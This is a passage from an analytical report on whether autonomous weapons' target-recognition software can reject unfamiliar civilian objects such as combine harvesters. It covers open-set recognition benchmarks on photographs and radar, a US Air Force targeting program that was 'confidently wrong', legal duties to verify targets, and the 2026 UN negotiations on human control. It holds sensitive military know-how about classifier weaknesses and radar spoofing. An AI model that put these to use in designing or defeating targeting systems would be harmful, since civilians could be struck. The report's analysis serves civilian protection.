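The obvious remedy is to add names of things that are not targets. In a method called NegLabel, the software adds up the picture's similarity to all the known names, after dividing by 0.01 and raising e to the result, and calculates what share this is of the total for known and added names together. If that share is low, it rejects the picture. Suppose the developer adds one name to the three military ones:

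- "Combine harvester" has a similarity of 0.29 with the picture. The known names' share falls to about 2%, and the system rejects the harvester.
- "Excavator" has a similarity of 0.25. The share is about 52%, and the outcome depends on the threshold.
- "Sailing boat" has a similarity of 0.15. The share stays above 99.9%, and the system accepts the harvester as a tank.

The results depend on having the right names. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing names and averaged the false acceptance rate at 95% over the eight models.

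| Added names | Average false acceptance rate at 95% |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary database | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 near relatives of the known categories, suggested by an AI language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

The dictionary words did little because the method picks those least like the known categories. They worked very well on the plants, with an average false acceptance rate of 1.2%, compared with 40.4% for the near relatives. A developer would want both kinds of name, but on Fi-ImageNet-1k combining them was no better on average than using the near relatives alone, and even the best model with the best practical list accepted 51.2%. Adding more near relatives did not help beyond about 40 names for each known category.

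The method in the last row requires knowing in advance which objects will appear, so it is not usable. But it shows that the models can usually distinguish these objects when given the right words, and the best model accepted only 6.0% of them. This is encouraging for a weapon with a narrow task, because someone who knows the area can list the machines that work there. The list will protect a harvester that is on it but give much less protection to a machine that nobody thought to include.

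AI systems that answer in sentences do not need a fixed list. If asked what is in the field, such a system might well answer "a combine harvester". Rozumnyi and colleagues used one, GPT-5.4, to describe each image for their annotators, though people made the final decisions. Neither the 168 combinations nor the eight matching models include such a system, so the false acceptance rates above do not apply to it. A weapon that used one would still need a rule for classifying each description as "target" or "not a target", and its developers would have to measure how often the description and the rule together led the weapon to accept a civilian machine as a target.

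### What web-scale models still fail to recognize

A name on the list helps only if the model can connect it with the picture. Luo, Yang and colleagues examined this in *What Remains OOD?* (October 2026) with a test called OODConceptBench. They chose 560 short phrases in seven groups and collected pictures for them from web searches and image generators. They then removed pictures that closely resembled common ImageNet categories, which left 30,752. From these they selected a harder set of 14,285 that one of OpenAI's early CLIP models scored as poor matches for their phrases.

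Luo and colleagues tested 37 vision-language models, all of which match pictures to phrases. They counted a picture as recognized if its similarity to the correct phrase exceeded a threshold. They set each model's threshold so that only about 5% of 2,000 ordinary reference pictures exceeded it for any of the phrases.

The best model recognized 79.8% of the pictures in the full set and 59.6% in the harder one. On the harder set, the average over all models was highest for synthetic and fictional things, at 68.9%, and lowest for fine-grained categories and textures, at 24.6%. Fine distinctions were also difficult with the close relatives in ImageNet. The other groups include things that have changed over time, things specific to particular cultures, and pictures with unusual surroundings or viewpoints. Unusual surroundings and viewpoints are largely changes of conditions rather than new categories.

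These figures are not false acceptance rates, because a model that fails to connect a picture with "combine harvester" does not necessarily call it a tank. But the added name then gives no protection, and the model assigns the picture to whichever other name on the list fits best.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that newer models are not reliably better. On the harder set, average recognition was 22.8% for models released in 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, recognition fell in five of the seven groups.

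The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. The 2025 figure comes from four versions of one model, SigLIP2. The 2023 average includes a deliberately small-scale model that recognized almost nothing. The 2021 models are all early CLIP models, and the harder set was chosen using one of those models' failures, which partly explains their low score. Web searches return errors, so some pictures may not show what their phrases describe, and those pictures will match their phrases poorly. The differences between groups of concepts are more informative than the trend over the years.

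The image features of these models seem to contain more information than the models use when they match pictures to names. In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of a CLIP model to separate the harder pictures from ordinary ones. It was right 60% of the time when trained on one labelled example of each kind, and 87% of the time when trained on 30 of each. Developers who know which machines work in an area may therefore do better to collect a few dozen pictures of each machine than to type in its name.

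## Whether the results carry over to radar, infrared and the battlefield

Many weapons search for targets with radar or heat sensors, which is a different task from telling a Denison barb from an electric ray in a photograph. Researchers who work with military sensors usually train a classifier on some of the vehicle types in a collection, hold back the others, and measure how well it rejects them. Some of their error rates are far lower than those for ImageNet lookalikes. But the held-back vehicles are few and mostly military, and they usually come from the same collection as the known ones, so the results are weak evidence that a classifier would reject a harvester.

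### Tanks, trucks and one bulldozer

Most of the radar studies use MSTAR, a public collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. SAR combines many echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite into one detailed picture, and it works day or night in any weather. MSTAR shows ten types of vehicle from all sides. Eight are armoured or carry heavy weapons, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. The other two are a ZIL-131 truck and a tracked D7 bulldozer, the vehicle in the collection most like a harvester.

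In the standard MSTAR test, researchers train on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15 degrees. Ordinary classifiers now get about 99% right. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that MSTAR scores are close to saturation and that the dataset's limited size and variety may hide the difficulties of real use.

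The DSIAC collection, named after a Pentagon information centre, contains visible-light and thermal images of six military vehicles, a pickup and a sport vehicle, taken from one to five kilometres away. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) trained a network on five randomly chosen types and held back the other three, then repeated this with different random choices.

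The method gives each known type its own yes-or-no classifier. If the main network labels an image "T-72", the T-72 classifier accepts or rejects that label. The AUROC was 94.9% for visible images and 92.9% for thermal ones. A simple threshold on the softmax probability did almost as well, with 94.7% and 92.0%.

Distance mattered more than the choice between those two methods. The new method reached 98.6% on visible images and 96.3% on thermal ones at one kilometre, but only 92.0% and 87.5% at three kilometres. The results at three kilometres also varied by several points from run to run. A distant vehicle covers fewer pixels, which gives the network less detail.

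### Rejecting unfamiliar vehicles on radar

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report the most impressive radar result in *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*. They trained a network on three MSTAR types, the T-72 and two armoured troop carriers (the BMP-2 and BTR-70), and held back the other seven, including the bulldozer. During training, they repeatedly treated some of the known types as unfamiliar and taught the network to reject them.

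It then accepted only 0.4% of the images of unfamiliar vehicles and 99.7% of the images of known ones. OpenMax did worse, accepting 20.7% of the unfamiliar and 74.9% of the known. At a 0.4% false acceptance rate, a weapon would wrongly accept about one of 200 farm machines, compared with 80 for the hypothetical tank classifier.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, trained on the seven types that Wang and colleagues had held back, and held back the other three. They built patterns of radar scattering into the first layer of their network. It classified 89.0% of the test images correctly, counting a rejected unfamiliar vehicle as correct. The figure was 86.7% for a threshold on the raw score, 86.8% for the method of Safaei and colleagues, and 73.7% for OpenMax.

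The choice of which vehicle types to hold back changes what an error would mean in war. Xiao and colleagues held back only armoured fighting vehicles. If a classifier mistakes an unfamiliar T-72 for a T-62, the label is wrong but the vehicle is still a military objective by nature. Mistaking the bulldozer for a T-72 could lead to an attack that kills a civilian driver. An average over held-back types counts both mistakes equally, so it may overstate the danger from one classifier and understate it for another.

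All three studies also begin with an image of a single vehicle, but a weapon first has to find the vehicle in a wider scene. Xiao, Li and Wang (2024), in *OSAD*, tested this step with satellite radar images of aircraft. They trained detectors on five types of aircraft, then tested them on those types and up to three unfamiliar ones. They scored the detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms.

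The new detector scored about 95% on known aircraft but at most 18.4% on unfamiliar ones, where a standard detector scored zero. In the test where the new detector scored 18.4%, it mistook 64 unfamiliar aircraft for known types, compared with 108 for the standard detector. These results are much worse than those for single-vehicle images, though average precision and AUROC measure different things.

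### Recognizing the field instead of the tank

A classifier can do well on MSTAR without seeing a vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every image in both training and testing, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers have known since the early 2000s that the type of vehicle in MSTAR can be identified from the ground around it.

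Shaya then repeated this on a newer and much larger collection. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents 194,324 radar images of 40 vehicle types in five scenes, although Shaya notes that this total counts each image twice. All 40 types are civilian, including cars, buses and trucks. The table shows the share of vehicles that the network identified correctly.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
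|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the last row, the network was trained on backgrounds of sandstone and bare soil, then tested on a factory, a town and woodland. Its accuracy fell sharply, but it did better when Shaya hid the surroundings, because what it had learned about the ground was now causing errors.

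SARATR-X, a larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem. It relied on the background even more than a network pretrained on photographs, and it identified only 16.8% of the vehicles in the new scenes.

Shaya measured only how well networks sort known vehicles, but the finding also casts doubt on the reported rates of rejecting unfamiliar ones. If the ground gives away which vehicle is in the picture, a network could reject the bulldozer because of the soil around it. This may partly explain the very low false acceptance rate that Wang and colleagues found. The soil would not help a network reject a harvester in the same field as the tanks. Researchers could check by repeating the tests with the ground blanked out, which Shaya says takes few resources.

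### Familiar vehicles from unfamiliar angles

A vehicle's radar image changes a lot with the viewing angle, because different parts reflect the signal and the shadow changes length. Shaya trained networks on some downward angles and tested them at others, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

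A new angle also makes it harder to reject new vehicles. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained on six MSTAR types and held back four. The false acceptance rate was 0.4% at nearly the same angle as in training, but 8.0% when the angle changed. The higher rate is probably closer to what a commander would get, although a developer would naturally advertise the lower one.

Armed forces often have pictures of most vehicles from most angles, with a few gaps. To imitate this, Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types at two angles and another ten at only the first, then tested it at the second. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network identified 9.0% of the images of the ten types correctly and assigned 89.5% to one of the other 30. When none of the 40 types had training images at the second angle, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding those images for 30 types made the network worse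 at identifying the other ten.

Shaya argues that the network uses the viewing angle to classify vehicles. Every training example from that angle showed one of the 30 types, so the network assigns any vehicle viewed from there to one of them. Shaya calls these mistakes confident but reports no confidence scores. The network had trained on all 40 types and had no option to reject an input, so the mistakes are not false acceptances of unfamiliar objects.

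A similar failure inside the US Air Force became public in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, of a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, and then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

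Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but was confident that it was right 90% of the time, "so it was confidently wrong". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which makes the case sound closer to combat than it was. The original account describes a test with data from a second sensor. The target was still surface-to-surface missiles, so the test shows the effect of changed conditions and gives no false acceptance rate for unfamiliar objects. The account also doesn't include how many images the Air Force used or how the program calculated its confidence. The case does show that a military program's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls sharply, and a confidence threshold would have helped little there.

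A separate check for unusual images does not reliably solve this. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types. They used the nearest-neighbour method to flag images unlike the training data, with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of images like those in training. Several of the researchers work for the US Navy and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

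The check flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of random noise, but it did worse on real radar images. When the radar pointed down at about 30 degrees, well outside the training range, one network classified 81% of the vehicles correctly, but the check flagged 96% of the images. A weapon that held fire on every flagged image would have held fire on most of the vehicles it had correctly identified. For another network, the check flagged nearly as many images, 88%, but the network classified only 26% correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such flags cannot substitute for a measure of accuracy. They did not hold back any vehicle types from training, so they could not measure how often the check would miss a new one.

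Shaya suggests a simpler safeguard for unfamiliar viewing angles. The radar's viewing angle is always available, so the software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each type of vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A rule like this might well have caught the Air Force's problem, but it would not catch a harvester seen from a familiar angle.

### Why military targets could be easier

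Tests on everyday photographs may still exaggerate the difficulty of open-set recognition. A weapon may need to recognize five kinds of vehicle rather than 1,000 kinds of object, which leaves fewer categories for an unfamiliar object to resemble. Radar images also preserve scale, so a car appears several metres shorter than a tank at any distance, whereas a toy tank and a real one can look the same in a photograph.

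Safaei and colleagues' results provide some support for this. They also tested their method on CIFAR-10, the collection of small everyday photographs. With six known categories and four unfamiliar ones, its AUROC was 73.6%, about 20 points lower than on the vehicles. The softmax threshold's AUROC fell even further, from over 90% to 67.7%. The short target list may not explain the gap, because the two collections differ in many other ways, but a poor score on everyday photographs does not guarantee a poor score on vehicles.

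Some sensors also detect physical signatures that few objects other than the target share. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) uses micro-Doppler signatures, the small shifts in radar frequency that moving parts such as a drone's rotors produce. The ICRC gives the similar example of a submarine's sonar signature. A weapon that is set to detect one distinctive signal, in a place with little else to detect, may have a very low false acceptance rate even without a sophisticated rejection method.

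The argument is much weaker for vehicles on land. A combine harvester is roughly as big as a tank, so its size in a radar image does not rule out a tank, and the two may be in the same field. Radar also does not record colour or markings, which might help a camera tell them apart.

### Too few kinds of vehicle

MSTAR has thousands of images but very few vehicle types to hold back from training. In the version that Xiao and colleagues describe, each type is represented by a single vehicle with its own serial number, imaged by radar hundreds of times. More images of the same bulldozer would add little information about other types of vehicle, such as excavators.

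Suppose a classifier reliably rejects all seven types that researchers hold back, and suppose, generously, that those seven are a random sample of the unfamiliar types a weapon might meet. If the classifier would wrongly accept a share p of all unfamiliar types, the chance that it rejects all seven is (1 − p)⁷, which is still 5% when p is about 35%. A perfect score on seven types is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a classifier that mistakes about a third of all unfamiliar types for targets.

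With 40 types and a perfect score, the upper limit falls to about 7%. Researchers would need about 300 types to bring it down to 1%. Even these limits are optimistic, because the vehicles in MSTAR are not a random sample of what a weapon would meet over farmland.

ATRNet-STAR's 40 civilian vehicle types could make a better test if the classifier were trained only on military vehicles. But if the military images came from MSTAR, the two groups would come from different radars. MSTAR images have a resolution of 30 centimetres, compared with 12 to 15 in ATRNet-STAR. A classifier could reject every civilian vehicle because its image is sharper, even if it couldn't tell a bus from a tank. A fair test needs images of both groups taken by the same radar in the same fields, and then again in fields that the classifier has never seen.

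### When someone else chooses the objects

A false acceptance rate depends on which unfamiliar objects appear in the test and how often. A classifier that always rejects 19 of 20 unfamiliar vehicle types and always accepts the twentieth has a false acceptance rate of 5% if all 20 are equally common. If half of the unfamiliar vehicles in an area belong to the twentieth type, the same classifier's rate is 50%.

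Such a mix could occur by chance at harvest time, or an adversary could create it deliberately, since the adversary controls many of the vehicles in the area and can learn from what a weapon has already struck. The adversary can also bring in new military vehicles, which a classifier may reject as unfamiliar or confuse with something else. A laboratory average therefore does not predict battlefield performance, even if the laboratory used the right sensor and realistic terrain.

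DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, dealt with surprises of this kind more generally. It funded AI systems meant to notice and adapt when their surroundings changed in ways their developers had not prepared for. Separate teams devised many of the changes. Much of the work used games and simulations, including Monopoly with altered rules. Monopoly scores can't be converted into false acceptance rates for vehicles, but using separate teams to devise the changes would suit weapons testing, because developers tend to test for surprises they have already thought of.

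Outsiders can't compare these results with the performance of weapons in service. Armed forces do not normally publish the categories their target recognition software uses, the vehicles in its training data, its rejection threshold, or its false acceptance rate for civilian objects. It is often unclear whether a weapon can reject an unfamiliar object at all. Some errors come to light only after an accident, as when a US Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003. Because armed forces have images that academics lack, fielded systems may perform considerably better than those in the published research, or they may have the same weaknesses.

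In public, manufacturers mostly discuss who makes the strike decision rather than error rates. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with Military Times said it always leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. If such a drone misidentified a harvester, the harvester would first appear as a marked target on the operator's screen, and the public would probably never hear of the mistake if the operator noticed it.

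## Who must verify the object that the weapon selects, and when

An operator who confirms a marked target on a screen has verified that particular vehicle, even if badly. When a weapon strikes without human confirmation, the only person involved may be a commander who approved "tanks in this area" an hour earlier and never saw the harvester that the weapon hit. Whether the strike breaks the law depends on what Article 57 required that commander to do, and when.

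### The four parts of verification

Article 57(2)(a)(i) tells attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it lists no steps. Sari derives four from its wording, its drafting history and national military manuals:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Legal characterization, which means deciding whether the target is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully strike.
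4. Confirming the individual object, which means making sure that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the other steps were about.

In an ordinary air strike, different people verify the target at different times. A drone crew films a rocket launcher under some trees, an analyst checks the film against other reports, and a legal adviser confirms that the launcher is a lawful target. Days later, a pilot has to establish that the vehicle in the sight is that launcher. NATO calls this last step positive identification, and Sari argues that attackers have not fully met the duty to verify until they complete it.

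The commander who approved tanks got the legal characterization right, since a tank is a military objective by nature. The mistake occurs when the software treats 94% as reliable and confirms the wrong vehicle. Sari makes the same point with rocket launchers. A person can know that launchers are military objectives as a class without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

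The courts have also looked at individual targets. In the *Strugar* case, on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. It did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In *Dragomir Milošević*, its appeals chamber refused to judge attacks by the character of the zone where they took place. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, but the same reasoning applies, so knowing that there were probably tanks in a district does not verify that a particular vehicle there is a military target.

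Verification also has to stay current. The British military manual requires commanders to keep reviewing their target lists. Its example is a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the enemy unit has moved elsewhere.

### Before activation or after it

Sari concludes that a commander can't fully meet the duty to verify a target when activating the weapon, because there is not yet an individual object to confirm. If the weapon selects its own target, it also has to confirm that target. The same applies to weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

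The ICRC, by contrast, treats each strike as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon, because it holds that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful. It supports this view with the 1996 rules on landmines, which apply several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

Sari objects that if only people may carry out the legal parts of verification, and one of those parts has to wait until the weapon has found an object, then no weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it would allow autonomous weapons to be used against objects that are military objectives by nature. On Sari's argument, the ICRC therefore has to give up the claim that a machine may never carry out any of the legal parts.

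The dilemma is a stronger objection to the ICRC's general principle than to its practical advice. A commander who knows that an area contains enemy tanks and nothing else that could trigger the weapon has, in effect, confirmed every possible target in advance. The ICRC's proposed limits would bring real operations closer to that situation, although they would do little to achieve this over farmland.

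The ICRC says that attackers must keep their information up to date until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued in advance aren't sufficient precautions by themselves. This is in some tension with the ICRC's own position on completing the assessment at activation, unless someone keeps watching afterwards.

Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but in Sari's reading it doesn't say what tools they may use. Under Sari's alternative, they may hand verification to software only if it meets the standard the law sets for people. If a person could feasibly verify the target more reliably, the duty requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. The exception is when the delay would lose so much military advantage that the loss clearly outweighs the added protection, which is easier to imagine with an incoming missile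 than with a vehicle crossing a wheat field at the speed of a harvester.

On both views, verification failed in the harvester strike, but at different times. For the ICRC, it failed when the commander activated the weapon without ruling out such a strike. For Sari, it failed when the software confirmed the wrong object, and the people who relied on the software remain responsible for that error. In Sari's view, good enough open-set recognition could make it lawful to use the weapon over farmland, but the ICRC would still want a person to have made the legal judgement.

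States and their lawyers haven't settled who must verify the object that a weapon selects, or when. At a workshop held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in November 2022, 27 legal experts disagreed about the rule that an attack must be directed at a "specific military objective" (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, 2023). Some thought that a class of objects, such as tanks, could be specific enough, although the phrase is traditionally read to mean one person or object.

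The United States has argued that a commander may use a weapon against specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. Bruun and colleagues describe the American view as accepting some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike if it stays within its target profile and a set area. A harvester that the software labels "tank" fits the profile, unless "profile" refers to what the commander had in mind.

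### A radar signal and a learned shape

How much verification the weapon has to do varies a lot between designs. Sari works through two configurations modelled on real Israeli weapons.

The first is based on the Harpy, a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles while it searches and destroys itself when it strikes. According to its manufacturer, it flies to an area set before launch and searches for radar emissions, so nobody needs to know beforehand where any radar is. It compares each emission with a library of known air-defence radars and dives at a match. If the radar switches off before impact, the weapon aborts the attack.

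The second example is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that uses a camera and deep learning to recognize targets. Normally, the crew assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari instead imagines the weapon searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knew at launch. If it finds several, it ranks them and chooses among them. The example shows what such a weapon would have to do, but it is not evidence that the SPICE-250 has done this.

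| Part of verification | Radar-seeking weapon | Camera-guided weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon listens for emissions | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the level of certainty; the weapon compares the signal with the library | People set the level of certainty; the weapon compares the image with learned features |
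| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Confirming the individual object | The weapon, just before it dives | The weapon, which must then track the object until it strikes |

The two weapons measure very different things, although the division of work looks nearly the same. The radar-seeking weapon recognizes its target by the hostile emission, which also defines the target category. The camera-guided weapon uses what Sari calls proxy features, which only stand in for the legally relevant ones. A self-propelled gun is a lawful target because it is an enemy weapon, but a network may recognize it by its tracks and long barrel. The camera-guided weapon's verification is therefore only as good as the link between the proxy features and the legally relevant ones.

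An unfamiliar object such as the harvester, which also has tracks and a long tube, breaks that link. But the harvester doesn't transmit like an air-defence radar, so the radar-seeking weapon has no signal to match.

The camera-guided weapon has a second risk because time passes between identifying a target and striking it. It might correctly identify a gun, lose sight of it behind a barn, and pick up a harvester on the other side. The radar-seeking weapon avoids this risk because it strikes as soon as it has confirmed the signal.

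Sari also raises the possibility of a weapon changing its own target profile as it learns, which would partly redefine the category that people had approved. This may not apply to the actual SPICE-250, whose manufacturer describes learning a target's characteristics "ahead of the strike".

Sari's account may slightly overstate the reliability of the radar-seeking weapon. An emission can identify a model of radar without showing who owns it, and a neutral country may operate the same model. Airports, ships and weather stations use radar too. The weapon will ignore an unfamiliar civilian radar only if it requires a close enough match, so its developers must choose a rejection threshold, as developers of an image classifier do. An enemy could also transmit a false signal from a civilian site. The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon will respond to this kind of deception, known as spoofing.

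### How certain the attacker must be

The law doesn't require perfect knowledge, so a weapon that sometimes makes mistakes may still be able to verify targets. But governments disagree about how much certainty is enough. The table lists the main standards that Sari collects.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a military objective |
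| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation" |

Suppose an analyst has weighed all the evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that a vehicle is a tank and a 40% chance that it is a harvester. Norway's wording would allow the attack, and the French and Spanish wording probably would not. A British officer could reasonably call 40% a substantial doubt. The American standard depends less on the number than on whether the belief was honest and supported by evidence. The 1987 commentary would require the attacker to look again, as it would in almost any real case, so many lawyers reject its standard as unrealistic.

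Even this comparison makes the standards look more precise than they are. Manuals can mix law with policy, and an army may ask its soldiers for more certainty than it believes the law requires. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a misidentification. For example, an object diving towards a ship justifies a faster decision than a vehicle parked in a field.

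This is a problem for designers because someone sets the rejection threshold before the weapon encounters any object. A commander could raise it for farmland and lower it for the desert, but the legal standard can change within a single mission. Setting the threshold at 51% wouldn't meet Norway's standard either, because a match score isn't the probability that the target is lawful. Bruun and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify an acceptable level of accuracy for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

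### Is "none of these" a doubt?

The presumptions of civilian status apply in cases of doubt, and software does not have doubts. The lawyer Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, argues that words such as "doubt" clearly refer to human thinking. A state could therefore insist that people apply the rules containing such words, or directly control the functions that apply them.

In Sari's more practical view, the presumption prescribes what must happen when the available information is not good enough, but not who or what must apply it. A weapon that holds fire below a set confidence level produces the required result. Whether a reasonable commander would accept that level is a question about the system's design.

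Sari seems right that the effect is the same, since the harvester's driver is equally safe whether a gunner hesitates or the software returns "none of these". But the software's output and the legal doubt don't always coincide. Software may reject a tank under snow when a person looking at the same picture would have no doubt. The attacker then loses a target, but civilians aren't harmed. The danger is that the software may accept a harvester that would make a person hesitate.

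The presumption for objects is also narrow, because Article 52(3) covers only doubt about whether a normally civilian object is being used for military action. With the harvester, the doubt is about what the object is. If the attacker can't tell a harvester from a tank, it isn't clear that the presumption applies, and the harvester's protection depends mainly on the general duty to verify. Article 50(1) protects the person in the cab more directly, but a classifier that labels only vehicles doesn't classify that person.

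A closed-set classifier has no output for "none of these", so it gives every object one of its known labels. A commander who knows that there are farms in the area has good reason to doubt any such label, and using a classifier that can't represent this doubt doesn't remove it.

Sari would allow attackers to delegate all four parts of verification only if the system can verify targets "above the threshold of doubt". A closed-set classifier, which can't answer "none of these", can't meet this condition where unfamiliar objects are likely, unless another sensor or a person compensates. The missing answer may make no difference where there are no unfamiliar objects, as in a well-surveyed stretch of desert. A classifier that can give this answer may still fail the condition, given the high false acceptance rates on Fi-ImageNet-1k. A lawyer will therefore learn much more by asking how often the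 weapon answers "none of these" when it should than by asking only whether it can.

### When a mistake breaks the law

Even so, a strike on a harvester isn't always illegal. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, one proposal would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. The United Kingdom objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the conference settled on requiring attackers to do everything feasible. Sari therefore describes verification as a duty of conduct, so a bad result doesn't by itself prove a violation.

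When judging what verification is feasible, a commander may consider the danger to a reconnaissance team or another unit's need for the only drone. More verification is feasible for an army with many sensors than for one with few.

Bruun and colleagues found apparent agreement that an unintended strike is not a violation if it results from a malfunction or mistake that nobody foresaw and the attacker took enough care to comply with the law. How much care is enough is still undefined.

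Suppose developers have tested the tank classifier on hundreds of civilian machines, including harvesters, in fields like the ones where the commander will use it. They told the commander that they found very few false acceptances. The commander checks the area and activates the weapon. A rare combination of dust and low sun then causes the weapon to strike a harvester. This is a terrible accident, but both conditions are probably met.

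Suppose that the developers know the classifier can mistake unfamiliar vehicles for tanks but have never measured how often it does so with farm machines. The commander knows this too and activates the weapon over farmland during the harvest. They could foresee a mistake of this kind, even though nobody intended to hit a harvester or could have said which one the weapon would hit. The first condition is therefore doubtful. The second is also doubtful, because they could have tested the weapon and didn't.

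A weakness in the weapon is in one way worse if nobody has measured it, because a commander then has little basis for a good-faith judgement. If tests show that the weapon accepts 1% of farm machines as targets, the commander can weigh that risk and perhaps decide to take it. The experts at the 2022 workshop said that users should know, among other things, the risk of misidentifying targets, although many didn't think users needed deep technical knowledge of the software.

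Kwik and Van Engers (2021) set a stricter standard in *Algorithmic fog of war*. They write that a weapon is unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" that it will behave unforeseeably, and that good performance in tests isn't enough by itself. Taken literally, this standard might rule out most learned classifiers near civilians. It is hard to support a standard this strict when the law does not address failure rates, but their demand that armed forces evaluate reliability before use is much harder to dispute.

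An army fighting off an invasion might argue that it has no time for such tests. The feasibility standard leaves room for that argument, but it is weaker for farm machinery than for most other objects. Harvesters are neither secret nor armed, so an army can drive a few past the weapon's own sensor in an afternoon.

A commander whose manual doesn't mention unfamiliar vehicles, and who can't test the weapon at the front, may have done everything feasible. Responsibility may instead fall on the officials who knew of the weakness and left it out of the manual. Even a clear violation by the state doesn't necessarily make anyone a war criminal, because criminal law has its own requirements of knowledge and intent. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts warn against applying those requirements to the rules on attacks. If they did apply there, a state could defend a careless strike by showing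 that nobody intended it.

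## Whether limits on use or a human supervisor can make up for the weakness

A commander who can't rely on a classifier to reject harvesters can still use the weapon in areas without harvesters, or have someone watch it and stop it before it attacks one. The GGE's negotiators worked on both kinds of safeguard. How well they work depends mostly on the mix of objects in the area and on whether the supervisor has information that the software lacks.

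### What the states agreed on control

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Group's Chair presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to the Chair, the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and includes measures for doing so.

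Delegates argued even about word order. Earlier drafts spoke of "human judgement and control", but the final text puts "control" first. Israel objected that the earlier pairing encourages people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Pakistan preferred the old order and worried that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean something a machine does to itself.

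The measures are easiest to follow from the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025. Under that draft, states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
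- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft report of July 2026 no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In August the ICRC asked for it to be restored in the stricter form of "military objectives by nature", and it repeated the request at the final session. The Chair's revised wording at that session also left out the number of engagements, and Norway and Nigeria objected to the omission. The measure on mission parameters remained on the last day as paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye then said it reads the paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorized. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute,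 some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost.

States also disagree about whether the measures are binding. At the final session, Canada said they are not cumulative obligations, and Israel described them as practical tools for particular circumstances. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risk turning essential safeguards into options. Norway praised the Chair's wording for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That may be good diplomacy, but it gives commanders little guidance.

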